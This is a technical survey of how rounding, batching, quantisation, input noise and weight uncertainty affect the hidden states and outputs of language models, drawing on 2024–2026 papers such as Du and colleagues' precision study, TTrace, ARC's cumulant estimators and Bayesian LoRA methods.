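Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six language models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights in both 16-bit formats on the same GPU. The models always output the token with the highest logit, and repeated runs in the same format gave identical text. Switching formats changed the text for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. The 100% figure comes from Qwen models that became unstable in FP16 and sometimes produced invalid numbers inside the network, which is a different failure from ordinary rounding.

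Most of the detailed measurements are on TinyLlama, which has 22 layers. They compare a BF16 run with an FP16 run, and both contain rounding error. But FP16's epsilon is one eighth of BF16's, and on 100 school maths problems TinyLlama's FP16 text matched its FP32 text 90% of the time, compared with 42% for BF16. Most of the difference between the two runs is therefore BF16's error.

The distance between the two hidden states grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 at the first layer to 0.92 at the last. The relative error started at 0.39% and never exceeded 1.3%, so the hidden state must also have grown, by more than a hundredfold. The output weights then turned the hidden-state error into a typical difference of 0.026 per logit.

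Du and colleagues next asked whether this error explains which texts diverge. On the maths problems, 59 texts diverged and 41 agreed. They measured the diverging texts at the first differing token and the others at a random token. The average distance between hidden states was 1.02 for the diverging texts and 1.14 for the others, so the error was, if anything, smaller where the token flipped. The part of the error that affects the gap between the two leading tokens was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.025 and 0.026.

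The logit margin, by contrast, had a median of about 0.00001 in the diverging texts and 5.9 in the others. The lower figure is effectively zero because 30 of the 59 cases were exact ties.

Some of this contrast is built into the comparison, because a small error can overturn only a small margin and the researchers measured the diverging texts at the token that flipped. The equal size of the hidden-state errors is more informative, because it means that an engineer who watched only the error at each layer could not have told which tokens were at risk.

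The researchers also copied FP16 hidden states into the BF16 run, one layer at a time, for 34 flips that they could reproduce in a single step. Copying at any layer before the last produced the FP16 token in about 36% of cases, compared with 65% at the last layer and 71% after the final normalisation. A more accurate hidden state in the middle of the network usually didn't change the token when the later steps still ran in BF16.

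### Why more precision can lower agreement

To make results agree across formats, Du and colleagues redid parts of the calculation in FP32. Of the methods that worked, the one that took the least computation redoes the output step, which turns the last hidden state into logits. It does this only when the margin is below 0.001, which is the case for about 1% of tokens. The table gives the share of TinyLlama's maths texts that were identical in both runs.

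| Part of the calculation in FP32 | Identical texts |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Output step, at small margins only | 63% |
| Output step, at every token | 60% |
| Output step and final normalisation | 44% |
| All arithmetic, with the weights still stored in 16 bits | 88% |
| All arithmetic and all weights | 100% |

Adding the final normalisation to the FP32 part lowered agreement from 63% to 44%. This can happen because errors at different steps can cancel, so making one step more precise can increase the total error. If two steps shift a margin by 0.03 and −0.03, correcting only one of them leaves an error of 0.03 where there was none. A recomputed value can also change a later token that previously matched, after which the two texts diverge.

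The fall in agreement between the two formats was measured on 100 prompts, with an uncertainty of about ten percentage points on each figure. Agreement doesn't measure how close either format is to the exact result. Errors inside the layers still matter, since doing all the arithmetic in FP32 raised agreement to 88%. The remaining 12 points of disagreement come from the weights, because the BF16 and FP16 copies of a weight are slightly different numbers.

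The LAMP method also uses higher precision where the result is sensitive, by recomputing the attention products that most affect the softmax. Budzinskiy and colleagues consider only the effect on the next operation, because working out the effect on the rest of the network would take too much computation. They did not measure any gain in speed, since current chips don't support the mix of number formats the method needs.

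### Telling a software bug from rounding

Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, and a bug in the code that divides the work may make the numbers slightly wrong without causing a crash. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds such bugs by comparing the multi-GPU version's activations with those of a trusted single-GPU version. The two never match exactly, because they add numbers in different orders, so finding a bug requires knowing how much difference is normal at each layer.

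TTrace estimates normal rounding error by running the trusted version twice, with random changes about as large as machine epsilon added to the input of the second run. It uses the relative difference between the two runs at each layer as the estimate for that layer. It then runs the distributed version on the original input and flags any layer whose difference from the first trusted run is much larger than the estimate. A fixed limit doesn't work well because rounding error builds up with depth and different parts of the model use different formats. A full FP32 reference is often impossible because some fast GPU routines exist only for low-precision numbers.

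In BF16 models with up to 128 layers, normal errors stayed within a small multiple of epsilon, while the bugs in the case studies caused errors of around 100 times epsilon. A bug in an early layer can make all the later ones look wrong, so TTrace also overwrites each module's input with the same values in both versions. This removes the error carried over from earlier layers, so only the faulty module still differs.

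One of the bugs made the model look up the wrong vectors for some tokens. The error was large in the first few layers and then faded as later, correct layers absorbed it, so checking only the last layer could have missed it. Watching the training loss, the usual method, took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to show a 3% difference. TTrace found the bug in one step and 54 seconds. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two software packages for training large models.

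The supporting theory assumes that the weights are newly initialised and that the layers hardly magnify small changes, so the thresholds may not carry over to a model late in training. The method also can't find a bug that the trusted version shares.

### The same prompt in a different batch

Commercial services usually process several requests in one batch. The batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, so the same prompt may produce different activations depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama's final hidden states differed by 1.3% in relative terms between batches of one and eight, with the number format unchanged. The difference between BF16 and FP16 was 1.05%.

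Repeated runs with the same batch size gave identical text, so the variation isn't random, although it looks random to a customer who can't see the batch. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 study of this problem by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, and treat the problem as separate from the choice of format. Their own repair of the output step raised agreement by 17 points for single requests but didn't raise it for batches of eight. An engineer measuring error layer by layer has to keep the batch size fixed, or the difference between batches may be larger than the error under study.

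### Quantisation

Quantisation deliberately rounds weights, activations or both to a format with fewer bits. An extra run with the rounded weights but high-precision arithmetic shows how much of the error comes from the stored weights and how much from the calculation. In FP8, the first node's weights of 0.5 and 0.8 and its bias of 0.2 become 0.5, 0.8125 and 0.203125. Exact arithmetic on these numbers gives 2.328, so the stored weights contribute an error of 0.028. Storing the result in FP8 gives 2.25, which contributes −0.078. These two errors partly cancel, leaving a total error of −0.05.

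Under heavy quantisation, the margin no longer matters more than the error inside the layers. When Du and colleagues used FP8 only for TinyLlama's output step, 70% of the texts differed from the BF16 versions. Recomputing that step in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.25 made all 100 texts match. The threshold had to rise from 0.001 because coarser rounding overturns larger margins. But when they used FP8 for all 155 of the model's matrix multiplications, 90% of the texts differed, and the same repair raised agreement by only one percentage point. The hidden states had already drifted too far apart for a correction at the output step to help much.

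### Rounding at random

Rounding to the nearest number always moves a given value in the same direction. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring numbers at random, favouring the nearer one. In BF16, 2.3 lies a fifth of the way from 2.296875 to 2.3125, so stochastic rounding returns the upper number 20% of the time, and the average is exactly 2.3. Summing a thousand ones with stochastic rounding gives 1,000 on average, compared with 256 when rounding to nearest, although each run has some random error.

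Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, compared the two rules on DistilGPT-2, a six-layer version of GPT-2. They rounded every operation in a chosen part of the model to a few significant bits, including the running totals, which is harsher rounding than most hardware applies. They measured perplexity, a score for next-token predictions where lower is better. The unmodified model scored 62.5.

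With six significant bits in the MLPs, perplexity rose to 72 under stochastic rounding and 138 under rounding to nearest. With six bits in the output step, stochastic rounding did worse, with a perplexity of 5,054 compared with 519 for rounding to nearest. The last matrix of each MLP adds up 3,072 products, and its input activations are mostly positive, so errors from rounding to nearest tend to go in the same direction and accumulate. The inputs to the output step are centred on zero, so those errors tend to cancel, while stochastic rounding adds separate noise to each of the 50,257 logits.

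The size of the noise did not predict how much it raised the loss. Under stochastic rounding, noise from the last MLP matrices had a typical size of 6.2 at the logits, compared with 4.3 for noise from the output step. But the MLP noise raised the average loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) by only 0.05, while the output noise raised it by 4.40. Most of the MLP noise shifted all the logits equally, which does not change the softmax output.

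The increases in loss measured for separate parts didn't sum to the increase for the whole module either. Using four-bit rounding to nearest, the researchers lowered the precision of three parts of the attention module one at a time, and the increases in loss totaled 1.20. Lowering the precision of the whole module raised the loss by 2.56. Some of the gap may come from the softmax inside attention, which the separate tests left in high precision.

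### Exact arithmetic and wrong answers

Rounding can change the text a model writes without changing whether its answer is correct. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, wrote different programs in BF16 and FP16 for 73.8% of the tasks in a coding test, but Du and colleagues found that the two versions passed or failed together on 97.6% of the tasks. Its answers to maths problems were less stable, and 19 of 100 changed between right and wrong. Accuracy was still similar, at 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, because about as many answers changed in one direction as in the other.

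Even exact arithmetic produces a wrong answer if the weights lead to one. With FP32 weights and arithmetic, TinyLlama's two runs agreed on all 100 maths problems, but only two of the answers were correct.

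## Propagating input uncertainty through the layers

Even with exact arithmetic, a node's value is uncertain if the input is uncertain, for example because a sensor is noisy or a question could be worded differently. The input then has a distribution, and so does the value of every node. Engineers usually summarise a node's distribution by its mean and variance. They can estimate both by running the network on many random inputs, or calculate them layer by layer from the weights without running the network.

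### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling draws *N* inputs at random from the input distribution, runs the network on each, and takes the mean and variance of every node over the runs. If a node's standard deviation is σ, the estimate of its mean has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the mean is 3.2% of σ, and each additional decimal digit of precision takes 100 times as many runs. If the node's values are Gaussian, the relative error of the variance is √(2/*N*), or 4.5% for 1,000 runs.

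Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, checked this rule on a network with 12 internal nodes that estimates the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The network is simple enough that they could calculate the exact mean of its output. Going from 1,000 samples to a million cut the error of the sampled mean 32-fold, close to the factor of 31.6 (the square root of 1,000) expected from the rule.

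The formula does not depend on the network's width or depth. Sampling also needs no special treatment for attention or for routers that switch between experts, and it accounts for correlations automatically. It requires only a way to draw inputs. For a chatbot, an engineer could write or generate a few hundred paraphrases of a question. Because paraphrases differ in length, the engineer has to compare hidden states at a matching position, such as the last token before the answer.

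Sampling estimates rare events poorly. In the small network from the first section, sensor noise switches the second node on in 2.3% of readings, or about 23 in a thousand runs. The node's true mean is 0.0013, and the estimate from those runs has a standard error of 0.0004, or 28% of the true mean. An event with a probability of one in a million would most likely not occur in the sample.

### Calculating means and variances

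Moment propagation replaces the samples with formulas. For each layer it keeps a vector of means, *m*, and a covariance matrix, *S*, with the variances of the nodes on its diagonal and the covariances of pairs elsewhere. A layer that multiplies its input by weights *W* and adds biases *b* changes them as follows:

$$m \to Wm + b, \qquad S \to W S W^\top$$

Here *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns exchanged. In the small network, the first input is fixed at 1.0 and the second has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.25. The rule gives

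$$Wm + b = \begin{pmatrix} 2.3 \\ -0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W S W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & 0.06 \\ 0.06 & 0.0225 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.15. The covariance of 0.06 equals their product, so the correlation is 1, as it should be when all the noise comes from one sensor. This step is exact for any input distribution.

The nonlinear step needs more than a mean and a variance, because the effect of ReLU depends on the shape of the distribution. Most methods assume that the sum entering the node is Gaussian. If it has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and *t* stands for μ/σ, the output *z* of the ReLU satisfies

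$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \sigma\,[\,t\,\Phi(t) + \phi(t)\,], \qquad \mathbb{E}[z^2] = \sigma^2\,[\,(1+t^2)\,\Phi(t) + t\,\phi(t)\,]$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. The variance is 𝔼[*z*²] minus the square of 𝔼[*z*]. For a standard Gaussian, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean is 0.399 and the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The mean rises from 0 to 0.399 because ReLU removes the negative values that balanced the positive ones.

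The formulas also cover the second node of the small network, which the sensitivity calculation treated as permanently off. They give it a mean of 0.0013 and a standard deviation of 0.011. The noise at the logit margin had a standard deviation of 0.24, and the second node can add at most 0.011 times its weight into the margin.

If the input is Gaussian, the sums in the first layer are Gaussian too, so the formulas are exact there. In later layers the Gaussian shape is an approximation. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) gives the usual loose justification that each node adds up many values and such sums tend toward a Gaussian.

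### Treating nodes as independent

The version of the method that needs the least computation keeps only the variances and treats the nodes as independent. It takes about as much arithmetic as one extra run of the network, but it can overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty.

Suppose two nodes each receive a standard Gaussian input, and the next layer subtracts the second node's ReLU output from the first's. Each output has a variance of 0.341, so if the inputs are independent, the difference has a variance of 0.68. If the inputs are always equal, the difference is always zero and its variance is zero. If one input is always the negative of the other, the difference equals the first input, which has a variance of 1. Each node's mean and variance are the same in all three cases.

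The error from treating nodes as independent grows with width when a layer averages many similar nodes. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of *m* nodes that all copy the same input, which has variance 1, and an output that averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is also 1, but treating the nodes as independent gives 1/*m*, which is a thousandfold underestimate for 1,000 nodes.

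Residual connections, which every transformer layer has, cause the same problem. A layer that adds ReLU(*x*) to its input *x* is adding two correlated quantities. If *x* is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(*x*) has a variance of 0.341, *x* has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5, so the sum has a variance of 2.341. Ignoring the covariance gives 1.341, and this underestimate can recur at every layer.

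### Keeping the covariances

Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published the mean and variance formulas for ReLU in 1999. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, used them in image networks by replacing every activation with a mean and a variance and treating the nodes as independent. They trained the networks in this form, and the resulting uncertainties correlated well with the actual errors. This doesn't show that the variances at the internal nodes were right, because, as Kuang and Lin point out, training can compensate for a faulty propagation rule and make the output good even when the internal distributions are wrong.

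Wright and colleagues extended the calculation to covariances, with a series that works for many activation functions. For two ReLU nodes whose inputs are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, it begins

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2) = 0.25\rho + 0.080\rho^2 + 0.007\rho^4 + \dots$$

At ρ = 1 the series sums to 0.341, the variance of a single node. At ρ = −1 it sums to −0.159, the covariance that raises the variance of the difference to 1 in the example above. For weak correlations, the first term alone is close to the full sum.

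They tested the method on a classifier trained on handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise to test images, calculated the variance of each of the ten logits, and compared it with an estimate from 75,000 Monte Carlo samples. On average, the sampled variances were only 0.1 to 0.9% larger than the calculated ones. An earlier method that approximates the network by straight-line pieces was off by 38 to 73%. The result is encouraging because the weights had been trained, but the network was tiny by current standards.

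Two papers from 2026 replace the series with exact formulas. Thompson and McCrory give the exact mean and variance of the output for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and Gaussian input. Kuang and Lin do the same for several activation functions, including GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and for layers with a residual connection. To handle the residual connection, they calculate the covariance between a layer's input and the output of its nonlinear function.

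With more than one hidden layer, these methods are no longer exact, because the values entering the second layer aren't Gaussian. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a step function turns a standard Gaussian input into either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next node switches on only above 3, so it never does. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the first node's output, both equal to 1, exceeds 3 with a probability of 2.3%. Increasing the weight on the second node's output can make the resulting error arbitrarily large.

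Results are much better in ordinary cases. Kuang and Lin tested 36 networks of varied design with three levels of input noise. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between each method's answer and the best possible Gaussian. At the highest noise level, the median divergence for the first-order formula, which uses sensitivities, was about 340 times that of Kuang and Lin's method. For two versions of the unscented transform, which passes a few deliberately spaced inputs through the network, the medians were 33 and 2,000 times that of their method.

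All these methods have to store and update the covariance matrix, which has about 75 million distinct entries for a layer of 12,288 nodes. Calculating *WSW*ᵀ takes two matrix products, each requiring as much arithmetic as passing 12,288 inputs through the layer. An engineer could use the same amount of arithmetic to run about 25,000 Monte Carlo samples, which would give each mean to within 0.6% of the node's standard deviation and each variance to within about 1%.

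Transformers make this worse because attention mixes the hidden states of different tokens, which creates covariances between them. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes in about 7.2 million numbers, which form about 26 trillion pairs.

### Cumulants

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that calculation can beat sampling when both use the same amount of arithmetic. Their result is for one kind of network, an MLP with random weights and standard Gaussian inputs. The task is to estimate the mean of each output for one particular set of weights.

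Their algorithm tracks cumulants, which are quantities that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness, for single nodes and for groups of two or three. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero. For the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, the third cumulant is 0.326, because the values pile up at zero and have a tail only on the positive side. By tracking higher cumulants, the algorithm therefore records how far each layer departs from a Gaussian. The user chooses the maximum order, *K*, and with *K* = 2 the algorithm is a form of the covariance propagation described above.

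A linear layer transforms cumulants of every order by simple multiplication with the weights. For the nonlinear step, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when their input is Gaussian. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian input, it begins

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x^2 - 1) - 0.017(x^4 - 6x^2 + 3) + \dots$$

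The constant is the mean after ReLU. The later coefficients produce the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. For instance, the series multiplies ρ by 0.5² = 0.25 and ρ² by 2 × 0.199² ≈ 0.080. Wu and colleagues derive a more general formula that gives cumulants of any order from the same coefficients.

The algorithm must truncate the series, which fails when a node appears more than once in a cumulant. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different nodes is typically around 1/√*n*, where *n* is the width, or about 0.06 for 256 nodes. Higher powers of 0.06 are tiny, so the first term of the series gives 0.0150 when the full value is 0.0153. But a node's correlation with itself is 1, and so are all its higher powers. The first term then gives a variance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.341, and this 27% error does not shrink as the network gets wider.

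Wu and colleagues make two corrections. First, they expand the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, which lets them compute each node's variance directly from 𝔼[*z*²] and treat higher orders the same way. Second, when *K* is odd, they track one additional number that sums up the largest terms of the next order. For *K* = 1, where the algorithm otherwise tracks only means, this number is the sum of all the variances. The algorithm needs it because the mean after a ReLU depends on the variance before it.

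With both corrections, the algorithm's mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the networks got wider. Removing the corrections stopped the error from falling with width, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

### When calculation beats sampling

Monte Carlo sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Each run takes about *n*² operations per layer, so the total is proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm needs the same order of operations. A factorised version, which stores the higher cumulants in compressed form, needs only about *n*/ε². The proof holds on average over random weights, for a fixed depth and a large width, when the required ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*². It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers expect the result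 to extend to it.

| Method | Numbers kept for *n* nodes | Operations per layer | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *N* runs | 2*n* | *N* × *n*² | Chance, falling as 1/√*N* |
| Means and variances | 2*n* | About 2*n*² | Ignored correlations |
| Means and covariances | About *n*²/2 | About 2*n*³ | Departures from a Gaussian |
| Third-order cumulants, factorised | Proportional to *n*² | Proportional to *n*³, and rising with depth | Fourth-order and higher departures |

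The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 nodes wide. The researchers estimated the true means by running 17 billion Monte Carlo samples through each network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised algorithms were about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling at *K* = 4, the highest order tested. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

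The advantage shrinks because the calculation's error builds up from layer to layer, while sampling error doesn't depend on depth. In the tests, the mean squared error grew roughly in proportion to the depth raised to the power *K*, so when *K* is 3, doubling the depth makes the error about eight times larger. In narrow networks, raising *K* can make the estimates worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations and assume software that avoids duplicate work on symmetric tables. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, though they are still faster with two hidden layers. The researchers attribute the slowness to unoptimised code.

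ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms. According to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, the test networks have 32 layers of 256 nodes, far deeper than those in the paper. One graded entry scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference on the 50 public networks (skye_nygaard, 2026, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*). It still runs inputs through the network, but replaces random ones with a fixed set spread evenly over a sphere. The first phase had closed by 18 August 2026, when the results on held-out networks were still to come (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*).

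### Estimating rare outputs

Cumulants may be most useful for events that sampling is likely to miss. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if the node's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3, so the same algorithm can estimate that probability.

The third-order version of the cumulant algorithm was compared with 5,695 Monte Carlo samples, which take a similar amount of arithmetic. If an event has a probability of 1 in 570,000, about 99% of the time none of the samples contains it and the estimate is zero. In most of the remaining cases it appears once, and the estimate is 100 times too high. The root-mean-square error is ten times the true probability, so always guessing zero would do better. The cumulant algorithm's error for such events was under 30%. It remained the best of the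 methods tested down to probabilities of almost 1 in 57 million. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

An approach that needs less computation is to estimate the mean and variance from samples, then compute the probability from a Gaussian with those values. For rare events, this did better than plain sampling but worse than the methods that include the third cumulant. Small departures from a Gaussian matter a great deal far from the mean. For example, a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3 with a probability of 0.135%. With a skewness of 0.1, the standard correction raises this to about 0.194%, an increase of 44%.

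The researchers are interested in rare events for safety reasons. A model might do something catastrophic on one input in a billion, and no realistic number of tests would reveal it. But the event could become much more common if the inputs change after the model is released. An estimate calculated from the weights wouldn't require observing the event first.

### Trained networks and attention

The cumulant results don't yet apply to any model in use. They assume random weights, and training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm doesn't account for. ARC explains that specific high-order cumulants, which the algorithm drops, can become important in a trained network. An engineer could in principle track these cumulants, but would need to know which ones they are. ARC proposes to build up this information during training, with a small update at each step, but has not shown how.

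Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, minimizing the calculated error instead of the error on samples. The network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. This may be because the estimates became less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values.

The inputs are a further obstacle because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, and almost all the vectors in a Gaussian cloud around a token's vector match no token. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists real-world distributions, such as everything users type into ChatGPT, among the problems ARC still has to solve. Such a distribution has no formula and is known only through many examples.

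Propagating uncertainty through attention is difficult because each attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the uncertain hidden states. The rule for linear layers therefore doesn't apply. Softmax then acts on all the scores together. Kuang and Lin regard exact formulas for this step as an open problem.

Researchers have therefore used approximations, mostly to carry uncertainty about the weights through a trained transformer, although the same rules work for uncertain inputs. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) calculates the attention weights from the mean hidden states and treats them as fixed, so only the values being averaged keep their variance. It also ignores correlations between the nodes of the input. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) gives a variance rule for each part of a transformer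 and uses Monte Carlo sampling for the final softmax. Sampling is practical there because the final softmax happens once, while attention has a softmax in every head of every layer.

Fixing the attention weights can remove the uncertainty the engineer wants to measure. Suppose attention averages two tokens with values of 0 and 1, and the difference between their scores is a standard Gaussian. The output then equals the weight on the second token, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.21. With fixed weights, the calculated standard deviation is zero. The first-order formula, which lets the weights vary, gives 0.25.

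*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) compares holding the attention weights fixed with passing variance through the scores and the softmax. The second method is more faithful in theory, but its variances can grow quickly with depth because uncertainty in the scores multiplies uncertainty in the values at every layer. Tracking full covariances might prevent this, but the hidden states are too large to make that practical. Holding the weights fixed is also much faster, so the paper does not treat the more faithful method as the obvious choice.

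Research on rare outputs also includes trained transformers, but only small ones. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on language models with one to four layers. For a model of ordinary size, an engineer still has to run a set of prompts to measure the spread of a hidden state over them. A few hundred runs are also a good check on any formula, since their sampling error of about 5% is small enough to reveal a calculated standard deviation that is off by a factor of two.

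## Estimating uncertainty about the weights

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, so its node values and outputs are uncertain even when the input is fixed and the arithmetic is exact. Bayesian methods treat the weights as random quantities and use the spread of the resulting values as a margin of error.

### Averaging over plausible weights

The method starts from a prior, *p*(θ), which says how plausible each setting of the weights θ is before training. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data *D*:

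$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Here *p*(*D* | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the right answers in the data. The result is the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data and were plausible to begin with. The prediction for a new input *x* is an average over the posterior:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y \mid x, \theta_i)$$

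Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers draw *N* sets of weights, run the network with each, and average the probabilities.

In the small network from the first section, suppose the posterior for the weight of 0.8 gives equal probability to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The first node's value is then 2.2, 2.3 or 2.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The logit margin is 1.32, 1.38 or 1.44, and the probability of answer A is 0.789, 0.799 or 0.808.

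The average prediction doesn't show whether the networks agree. The entropy formula from the first section measures their disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The table shows the results, in bits, for three sets of three networks, all with an average probability of 0.6 for answer A.

| Probabilities of A | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
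|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 0.99, 0.80, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

In the first row, all the uncertainty is shared by the three networks, and in the last row, most of it comes from disagreement between them. All three could have learned the same mistake, so zero disagreement does not mean that they are right.

### Dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation

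Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen nodes to zero at each step and scales up the rest. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. The engineer runs the same input *N* times, with different nodes switched off each time, and treats the results as samples from an approximate posterior. This takes no extra training if the network was already trained with dropout, but each answer takes *N* runs. The main weakness is that the spread of the results depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. At a rate of 0.1, a node with a value of 2.3 is zero in a tenth of the runs and 2.56 in the others. Its standard deviation is 0.77 regardless of how much data the network was trained on.

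A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. An ensemble of ten takes ten times as much training, storage and computation per answer as a single network, which is infeasible for most large language models. The networks are also not guaranteed to be representative draws from the posterior, which is one reason their disagreement can be misleading, as in Young's proofs.

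The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. Near the best value of a weight, the training loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. If the bowl is steep, the data determine the weight precisely. The approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian whose variance is one divided by the curvature of the bowl. If 100 examples each contribute a curvature of 4, for instance, the standard deviation is 1/√400, or 0.05. With 10,000 such examples it falls to 0.005. For many weights, the covariance matrix of the weights and the resulting covariance of the logits are

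$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad \Lambda = J\,\Sigma\,J^\top$$

where *F* is the curvature from the data, λ is the curvature from the prior, and *J* holds the sensitivity of each logit to each weight. The second formula is the same first-order rule as for errors at nodes, applied to weights, and it fails in the same way when the changes are large. The approximation also ignores any good solutions outside the bowl. The matrix itself is a problem too, since 4.48 million weights would need about 20 trillion entries. Practical versions therefore approximate the curvature of each layer by a product of two much smaller matrices.

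### Posteriors over adapters

Since about 2023, most work on language models has applied these methods to a small add-on instead of the whole network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a layer's original weights *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to them:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W*₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, where *A* has eight rows and *B* has eight columns, contains 65,536.

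A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters on the same frozen model. Laplace-LoRA trains one adapter and fits the Gaussian around it. BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backpropagation, learns a mean and a spread for every entry of *A* during training, and leaves *B* fixed after training. Each sample of the weights is

$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \cdot \varepsilon)$$

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise for every entry. The training objective rewards a good fit to the data and penalises distance from the prior. According to *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025), BLoB needs about 1.5 times as many adapter parameters as plain LoRA, a separate optimiser and a carefully tuned schedule for the penalty.

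Two methods from 2025 are simpler. ScalaBL adds random noise to only *r* numbers per adapted layer, where *r* is the adapter's rank. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) takes a finished adapter and searches for the most noise it can add without worsening the fit to a chosen dataset by more than a small amount set by the engineer. TFB's spread therefore depends on that limit.

Many papers draw ten samples per answer, as *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) does. Ten samples are enough for a rough average probability, but a standard deviation estimated from ten values at a node has an error of about 24%.

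*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long each method takes per answer compared with a plain adapter. With four samples, dropout took about 4 times as long and BLoB 6.3 times. Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long, and an ensemble of three adapters 3 times. The paper's own method, which learns a compact distribution for both *A* and *B*, took 2.8 times as long with four samples.

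### What recent comparisons found

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, using Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They included temperature scaling, a non-Bayesian method that divides all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out examples. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a blank.

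| Method | ARC-Challenge, 0.6B | ARC-Challenge, 8B | ARC-Challenge, 14B | Winogrande (640 training examples), 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 36.3 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 26.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| Dropout | 34.8 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 27.0 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 24.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 21.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.7 | 42.9 | 45.7 | 13.6 |
| BLoB | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
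| ScalaBL | 12.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 11.0 |
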